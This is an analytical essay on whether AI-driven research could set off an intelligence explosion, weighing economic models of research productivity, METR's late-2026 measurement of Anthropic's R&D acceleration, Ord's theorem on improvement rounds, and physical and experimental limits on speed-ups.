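The best-known evidence against AI research speeding itself up comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they showed that maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers. By the time of the study, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found declines in research productivity in farming and medicine, and estimated that across the US economy it halves about every 13 years.

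This shows that β is above zero, which every serious model of the loop already assumes. Whether a loop could run away depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how much each one adds. Chip research grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, over four decades in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. That puts *r* at about five, even though chips are one of the clearest cases of falling research productivity. Chips could not design their own successors without people, so they did not cause an explosion.

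For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives an *r* of about a third, well below the threshold. The chip figure counts research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so it overstates what labour alone would achieve. Bloom and his colleagues' results suggest that *r* varies greatly from field to field, and software has to be one of the fields where it is high enough. Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggest it may be, though by a much smaller margin than for chips.

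### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, and that those who predict it have not given enough evidence. He points out that ideas are getting harder to find and that bottlenecks and physical limits could slow progress. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess programs.

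The chess example is weaker evidence against the loop than it looks. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A steady rise in points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the unit, as it does with years of progress. For the loop, the relevant unit is research output, and how much extra intelligence increases that output has to be measured directly.

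Thorstad then turns to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed little on a scale that runs from mice to superintelligence, but Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers one step near the human level, while an intelligence explosion requires returns to hold up over many steps beyond it.

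That objection seems right. A gap between two people is also a poor guide to what happens when the same gain must be made repeatedly from a shrinking stock of ideas. Chalmers anticipated part of the objection when he limited the thesis to perhaps a hundred steps, but limiting the number of steps needed does not show that each one can be taken.

Thorstad has a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom expresses the rate at which intelligence grows as optimisation power (the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). An AI that improves itself adds to the effort, so growth is explosive unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. For instance, a single missing insight might hold AI back for years,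 and finding it might then take the system from below human level to far above it. Thorstad answers that Bostrom describes how recalcitrance could be low but doesn't show that it is.

Since 2014, researchers have begun to replace the stories with estimates. Comparing λ and β makes it possible to study Bostrom's question with data, and partly meets Thorstad's demand for evidence. But the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and they come from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing rapidly. Thorstad's doubts about bottlenecks remain plausible under Whitfill and Wu's second model. His claim that the growth assumptions lack adequate support was fair in 2024. As of late 2026, they have some support, though less than one would want for a forecast this large.

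### Is the loop too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that real research is harder than benchmark tasks, that large gains in AI output bring much smaller gains in progress, and that developers need exponentially more resources, perhaps including better AI, to maintain their pace. He saw no signs of runaway acceleration when he wrote the essay in September 2026.

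Naam's estimate describes the loop as it is now, when people still do much of the work. Advocates of an explosion are mainly concerned with what happens once AI does nearly all of it. While people remain essential, doubling AI efficiency raises research labour by much less than a factor of two. As their share shrinks, each improvement in AI contributes more to the next. A loop that is five times too weak today could therefore become able to sustain itself without any change in how hard ideas are to find, but only if AI takes over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

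Naam's observation about acceleration has held up less well. Within six weeks, METR reported that the pace of progress at one leading developer had roughly doubled. Naam had acknowledged that he might be underestimating AI, as forecasters have repeatedly done. Still, the developer was adding chips and staff throughout, so the faster pace does not show that AI research would keep speeding itself up without them.

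### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic had invited the team, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which might have given it a reason to want a report of rapid progress, but its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down.

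Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast the company's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

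| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret because Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The overall judgement also covers only well-specified tasks, which AI does best.

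METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace of 1 gives the same number.

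The index is evidence that progress sped up, but for now the case for crediting AI rests largely on METR's judgement, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the full version. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

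Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of its August report, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it said that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

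### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger gain in research labour. Overall progress comes from software and computing power, so if only software speeds up, it has to advance two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research needs both people and experiments. If these contribute equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff say internal models multiply their work by about 12.

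Those self-reports could be too generous, and Cotra's assumption about experiments is a guess. But if the figure is roughly right, AI has added a great deal to the research workforce, as advocates of an explosion expected, and most of that addition doesn't turn into progress, as Naam argued. When people and experiments contribute equally, as the figure assumes, *r* must exceed 2 for AI research to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If Ho and Whitfill's estimates describe the joint effect of labour and computing power, none of their central values is that high. AI could then double the pace of progress while companies keep buying chips, but fail to sustain the acceleration if they stopped.

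The companies' other measurements show the same gap between activity and progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A more informative measure is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues.

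OpenAI began to publish similar data in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. The company expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of individual activity.

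The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. That software largely determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support, so this weakness directly affects the loop. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rising success rate may partly reflect better choices.

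### From a speed-up of 2 to one of 2,000

To fit 20,000 years of progress into a decade, progress would have to be 2,000 times faster on average. Anthropic's doubled pace is a thousandth of that, and it applies to AI capabilities on well-specified tasks, not to technology in general. If AI now took over all of the research and the pace had to rise another thousandfold on fixed computing power, the amount the software had to improve along the way would depend on the gap between λ and β.

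| λ − β | Rise in pace per doubling of *A* | Doublings needed | Total rise in *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Ho and Whitfill's average) | 31% | 26 | 50 million times |
| 0.28 (same *r*, λ capped at 1) | 21% | 36 | 60 billion times |
| 0.25 (the example above) | 19% | 40 | A trillion times |
| 0.10 | 7% | 100 | 10^30 times |

At a steady doubling every four and a half months, 40 doublings would take 15 years. In the example, the loop keeps shortening the doubling time, so 40 doublings would take about 14 months from when the pace had doubled. An *r* only modestly above 1 is therefore enough for extreme acceleration, as long as software can keep improving by factors of millions or trillions on the same chips.

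## How long an acceleration could last

Even if AI research speeds itself up, the acceleration may end long before it produces thousands of years of progress. Each round of improvement takes time, so the pace levels off once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Software, chips and energy supplies also have limits, which cap total AI progress however fast it comes.

### Solomonoff's model

In the speed explosion that Chalmers traces to Solomonoff, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the whole series fits within four years. Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), also includes money, and its acceleration takes longer.

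Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would fall faster if more computer scientists worked on it. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI systems, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers, then

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x* and (1 ÷ *x*) × d*x*/d*t* = 0.173 × *c*.

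Cheaper computing buys more AI researchers, who make computing cheaper still. The constant 0.173 gives a doubling every four years when *c* is 1. If *R* is also 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research ability as the whole human community has, and *c* reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

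For his forecast, Solomonoff used the middle case. He called infinity "a bit high" and predicted that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. He compared the effect to a single year that brought relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear fission, lasers and digital computers. In his equations, the community reaches 100 times its starting size only about six weeks before the infinity, and 2,000 times about two days before. Fitting 20,000 years of progress into a decade would mean averaging 2,000 times the starting rate of progress.

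Solomonoff warned that an infinity of this kind usually means the equations no longer hold. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Each past improvement had needed a radically new technology, and he wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

### Ord's theorem

Solomonoff's equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Ord examines the consequences in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and compares the improvement loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a continuous equation to describe the growth well, whereas a round of AI development can take months.

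In each round of improvement, an AI system produces a better successor, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If every round takes the same time, AI capability can't become infinite in a finite period, because only a finite number of rounds fit into that period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Growth can still be faster than exponential, for example if the gain in each round is proportional to the square of the system's capability.

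For capability to reach infinity in a finite time, infinitely many rounds have to fit into that time, and their gains have to add up without limit. If *T*ₙ is the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain in capability *A* from that round, Ord's theorem states that *A* has a singularity in the mathematical sense if and only if

Σ *T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

Large gains cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two examples, to which we can add a first round of one year:

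- **No singularity.** Round *n* takes 1/*n* years, so the rounds last a year, six months, four months and so on. Each multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. The gains are enormous, but the times add up to infinity, so *A* is finite on every date.
- **A singularity.** Round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/*n* to *A*. The times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains grow without limit. *A* therefore reaches infinity after about a century.

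In practice, the process that never reaches infinity grows far faster. If *A* starts at 1, it passes 10^600 within 25 months. In the process that does reach infinity, *A* has gained only about 415 after 99 years. The theorem rules out reaching infinity in most realistic cases, but it does not show that progress would be slow.

Kurzweil doubted the mathematical kind of singularity. Ord found that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred an equation in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A*. That gives the double exponential growth he had described in 2001, which never reaches infinity. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

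A measure of AI can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stops making errors, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon works similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon could reliably do the kind of tasks METR tests, however long they were, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work.

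### How short can a round get?

Some AI improvement loops are already very short. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools. But this changes only a small part of the system, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. Better methods for training a model from scratch take months to develop and use, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

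The longest training runs take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by making training more efficient so that a model of the same ability takes less time to train. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, so adding researchers doesn't always shorten a round of AI improvement.

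A 2,000-fold speed-up would be very hard to reach with long rounds. Software efficiency would have to double about every 100 minutes instead of every four and a half months. If each round still took three months, it would have to produce more than 1,300 doublings, a roughly 10^400-fold improvement. Rounds would therefore have to shrink to days, hours or less, and so would the time needed to check that each new system was better.

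Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum before AI capability reaches its ceiling. If each round then improves the system by a constant percentage, an explosion would pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at roughly a constant rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
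4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off, and the whole curve turns out to be S-shaped.

Only the second phase is an acceleration, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. A developer could not tell from its growth figures alone how long this phase would last. Suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite, though the usual equations might suggest that it would. Ord therefore wants developers to measure and report their generation times.

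Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule one out. He still considers milder accelerations dangerous. For example, if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much AI progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### How much room is left

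Improvements to software, chips and the energy supply would each eventually run into physical limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, February 2025), a rough research note, estimates how far away these limits are. It measures AI progress in effective compute, which counts a doubling of software efficiency as equal to a doubling of computing power. The estimates leave out regulation and other human constraints.

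| Source of growth | Possible increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^13 times | Comparison with human learning |
| Chips, current technology | 200 times | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Chips, near the physical limit | About 3 million times | Minimum energy needed to erase information |
| Energy for AI chips, on Earth | 300,000 times | A larger share for AI and far more solar power |
| Energy for AI chips, from the whole Sun | A further billion times | Solar collectors in space |

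The software estimate starts from the human brain, which Davidson and colleagues assume performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. They guessed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29. If each calculation were equally useful, the brain would learn 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6. They then allowed for learning methods better than the brain's, partly because people spend little of their lives studying and the brain evolved within biological constraints. These methods would multiply the efficiency gain by another 10^4 to 10^12, for a total of 10^9 to 10^17. The figure in the table is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

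Each step in this estimate is uncertain. If a model of GPT-6's expected ability needed only 10^26 calculations, the midpoint would fall from 10^13 to 10^10. The allowance for surpassing the brain is even less certain. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a later paper that simulates the software loop, Davidson said he had arrived at the limit by asking various people how AI could become more efficient than the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then having others review the results. He called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much greater than the range in the simulations, which would make a very dramatic explosion more likely than it is in them. A wider range should also include lower limits.

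The limit for chips has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per calculation, which gives 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 on chips at the time. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do more calculations per joule.

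AI chips used an estimated 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all of the Sun's output would allow another billionfold increase, but would require engineering on the scale of the solar system.

Multiplied together and rounded, the limits allow effective compute to grow about 10^24 times with energy from Earth and 10^33 times with all the energy of the Sun. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly from Google DeepMind, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which multiplies to 11.25 before rounding. At tenfold a year, effective compute would reach the physical limits in only about 24 years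 with energy from Earth, or 33 years with all the energy of the Sun. Software alone could keep improving for about 16 years if its efficiency doubled every four and a half months, or 27 years if it tripled every year.

The percentage count is the right one to compare with estimates of how AI speeds up its own research, because those estimates also measure pace as a percentage growth rate. If we counted absolute gains instead, the remaining room for software improvement would equal about two trillion years of progress.

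### Stalling below the ceiling

The acceleration could stop well short of these limits, because some gains are available only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Once developers have done either, they have to find something else to improve.

AI may also improve some parts of its own development much faster than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this could produce growth spurts. Suppose a model's efficiency depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up at first, then stalls when the other algorithm becomes the bottleneck. A part that is easy to improve may also be close to its limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most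 double the code's efficiency.

A lack of feedback could also limit an acceleration, because researchers need a way to tell whether each new version of a system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem for general abilities beyond the human level, where people may be unable to judge the results. If tests do not improve as fast as the systems, the improvement process might stall or start making the systems worse. AI could help design tests, but developers would then need a reason to trust the AI's judgement of its successors.

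The loops for chips and energy could increase the total room for growth by a factor of 10^11 or more. But manufacturing can't speed up without limit, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so these higher ceilings would take longer to reach.

### What a 2,000-fold pace would require

Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress in the standard model is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), where *A* is again software efficiency. To raise the pace *S* times, efficiency must therefore rise by a factor of

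*S*^(1 ÷ (λ − β)).

For *S* = 2,000 and a difference of 0.5, this is 2,000², or 4 million. For a difference of 0.25, it is 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion. The table compares several values with the low, middle and high estimates of how far software can improve.

| λ − β | Efficiency gain required | Limit of 10^9 | Limit of 10^13 | Limit of 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 million times | Possible | Possible | Possible |
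| 0.39 | 290 million times | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 0.28 | 700 billion times | Too high | Possible | Possible |
| 0.25 | 16 trillion times | Too high | Slightly too high | Possible |
| 0.10 | 10^33 times | Too high | Too high | Too high |

At the middle estimate, software can reach a 2,000-fold pace only if the difference is at least about 0.25. This threshold is 0.37 at the low estimate and 0.19 at the high estimate. Ho and Whitfill's average of 0.39 is above the middle threshold, as is the 0.28 that results from capping λ at 1, but both values are so uncertain that the true difference could be above or below it.

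The table also assumes that λ − β stays constant until the ceiling, but Chan and colleagues note that the returns to research effort must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches its limits. If growth tapers off along a standard S-curve, a difference of 0.25 requires a ceiling of about 200 trillion instead of 16 trillion, because the pace peaks only a fifth of the way to the ceiling.

A speed-up that peaks at 2,000 can also have a much lower average. In the favourable case, the difference is 0.5, software can improve by a factor of 10^13, and the first doubling takes four and a half months. The pace then reaches 2,000 times its starting value after about 15 months. If nothing slowed it down, software would hit its ceiling less than six hours later. By then it would have made as much progress as about 16 years at the original rate would bring, so the average speed-up over those 15 months would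 be only about 13.

A minimum time for each round of improvement would spread that progress out. An improvement of 10^13 is about 43 doublings. If each round doubled efficiency and took a week, the 43 doublings would take about ten months, and progress would settle at about 20 times its current pace. If each round took three months, they would take nearly 11 years, and progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as it is now. Shorter rounds would make a great difference to society, but they cannot increase the total improvement.

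At the current percentage rate, 20,000 years of progress in AI software would require more than 53,000 doublings, an improvement by a factor of about 10^16,000. The estimated limits are so far below this that no plausible error in them could make it possible. Measured this way, AI itself cannot make 20,000 years of progress in a decade or any longer period.

This calculation is about the pace of AI progress, and technology in general could progress quite differently. AI systems could keep working on medicine, materials and energy for decades after they had stopped improving. Even an intelligence explosion that ended within a year could therefore produce a research workforce large enough to speed up other fields for much longer.

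## Whether faster thinking would bring faster science and technology

The third premise is that a vast workforce of AI researchers would produce new medicines, materials and machines as fast as it could think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most explicit calculation. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the century from 1925 had run at that pace, people would have walked on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

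### A century in a decade

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold.

The forecast starts when AI contributes as much research as all human researchers together. The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing by then and that AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own software. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold and computing power doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive scenario, research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold in a decade.

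They then discount for ideas getting harder to find and for duplicated work, so 100 times as many researchers achieve only about 30 times as much in a year. They use the same growth equation as for the AI loop, but with values from Bloom and his colleagues for the whole US economy. Bloom's team assumed a λ of 0.75 and, on that assumption, estimated a β of 2.4. These values give an *r* of only about 0.3, so technology speeds up only while the supply of AI researchers keeps multiplying.

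With human researchers alone, the equation gives technological growth of 1.25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of such growth would fit into a decade if research effort rose at least 600-fold, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, research effort rises far more than that and produces more than 300 years of progress. The table adds three cases calculated from the same equation.

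| Rise in research effort over the decade | Years of progress | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 600-fold or more | 100 | 10 |
| 10 million-fold (conservative scenario) | Over 300 | 30 |
| 100 trillion-fold (aggressive scenario) | About 660 | 66 |
| 10^33 times (estimated physical limit, using all the Sun's energy) | About 1,700 | 170 |
| About 10^350 times | 20,000 | 2,000 |

A century of progress in a decade is therefore 1/200 of 20,000 years of progress in the same time. More AI researchers cannot close the gap because, with the two discounts, each tenfold rise in research effort adds only a few decades of progress.

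These are years of growth at the usual percentage rate, so they measure how long people would have taken to get equally far without AI. Measuring absolute gains instead gives much larger numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario makes technology about 50 times as productive, which is nearly 4,000 years of progress at today's absolute pace, and their aggressive scenario comes to about 300,000 years. But by this measure an ordinary century of steady growth counts as 200 years, so compounding accounts for much of the larger figure.

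### What AlphaFold did

AI has already done many decades of work in a year on one narrow task, predicting the shapes into which proteins fold. Researchers have used Google DeepMind's AlphaFold to predict more than 200 million of these structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. They must be assuming that experimenters keep getting faster, because laboratories add only about 15,000 structures a year to the main public database. At that pace, 200 million would take more than 13,000 years.

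The comparison overstates what AlphaFold achieved, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. AlphaFold mostly predicts a protein's final shape and does not fully explain why the protein folds that way or what it does in the body. Experiments also reveal details that matter for drug design, such as how other molecules attach to the protein. Biology as a whole did not advance by 80 years in that year, because knowing more structures removed only one of the many obstacles biologists face.

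### The slowest step

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main calculation treats research as if it consisted entirely of thinking. Suppose instead that a share *s* of the time a project takes cannot be shortened, and that everything else becomes *k* times faster. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*).

However large *k* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/*s*. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

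| Share that cannot be shortened | Maximum speed-up | Time left in a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year |
| 1% | 100 | 5 weeks |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 44 hours |

If faster thinking can't speed up a tenth of the work, it can fit at most a century of progress into a decade. A 2,000-fold speed-up requires that share to be below 0.05%. An experiment that now takes a week would have to finish in five minutes, but even *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium known for growing fast, takes almost ten minutes to double once.

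This limit applies to steps that have to follow one another. A laboratory that runs 200 independent projects at once can make 200 times as many discoveries as one that runs a single project, but it won't finish any of them sooner. How much faster science could go therefore depends on how often researchers need the result of one experiment before they can start the next.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI researchers start with the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so each increase in their number helps less than the last. They leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold, but by the end of the decade technology is progressing only about 13 times as fast. The average speedup over the decade would be about sevenfold, which amounts to less than a century of progress. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear"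 under this assumption, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

### Weak links

Economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. If *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, total output is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If every task but one had infinite output, *Y* would equal the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

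Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and the remaining tasks account for a share *s* of costs. If σ is 0.5 and no workers have changed jobs yet, output rises by a factor of 1/*s*, just as with the slowest step. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The gain would be larger if programmers then moved to the remaining tasks.

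Jones and Tonetti first use this model to explain past growth. They estimate that the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950. Most of the benefit came from giving more tasks to machines, which improve quickly, rather than from better machines for the tasks already automated. In a step they call "heroic", Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

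They then simulate two futures in which automation also speeds up the production of ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, a singularity in the mathematical sense. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

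Economists' and AI optimists' forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about how long the weak links will last, as Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, finds much of Jones's argument sensible but expects automation to arrive earlier. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. If 2% growth counts as a year of progress, that is about 6 years of progress per year in the first case and at least 13 in the second. Even the higher figure is much closer to a century of progress in a decade than to 20,000 years.

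Historical data are a weak guide to how long the links will last, because no earlier machine could do the work of a scientist. But in the model, one slow physical task that nothing can replace is enough to hold output back, even if AI succeeds at every intellectual task.

### A century of biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies this kind of reasoning to biology. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The AI can order materials, direct experiments and analyse the results. He expects this to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

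Amodei rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and lists what else can hold the task back:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them;
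- systems too complex or chaotic to predict;
- laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people;
- the laws of physics.

He bases his estimate of a tenfold speed-up on how biology has advanced. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

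CRISPR is a less clear example than it looks, because discoveries that seem overdue in hindsight often depended on others that nobody had made yet. Researchers first showed experimentally that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed about five years later. A cleverer biologist might have thought of the 2007 experiment sooner, but someone would still have had to run it.

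Amodei doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments and new equipment take time and repeated attempts. Too many things would have to work the first time. He is, however, open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average speed-up of 100 to 200. That is compatible with his doubts about a single year, because a fixed delay matters less over a longer period and many projects can run side by side. It is still at most a tenth of the speed-up that 20,000 years in a decade would require. The 1,000-year figure is his boldest, even though he sells AI and has every reason to emphasise its promise.

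### Shrinking the slow steps

The limit of 1/*s* is fixed only if *s* is, and AI could reduce it. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the other constraints over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several more ways:

- **Better theory.** Einstein developed general relativity by combining existing mathematics with thought experiments, and not just by collecting more data. AI could also go back over data that people have already gathered.
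- **Better experiments.** If experiments are the scarce resource, it becomes worthwhile to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing and designing each one.
- **Simulation.** Computer models could replace some physical tests in fields such as materials science, biochemistry and robotics.
- **Robots.** People directed by AI could run many more experiments at first, and robots could then take over.

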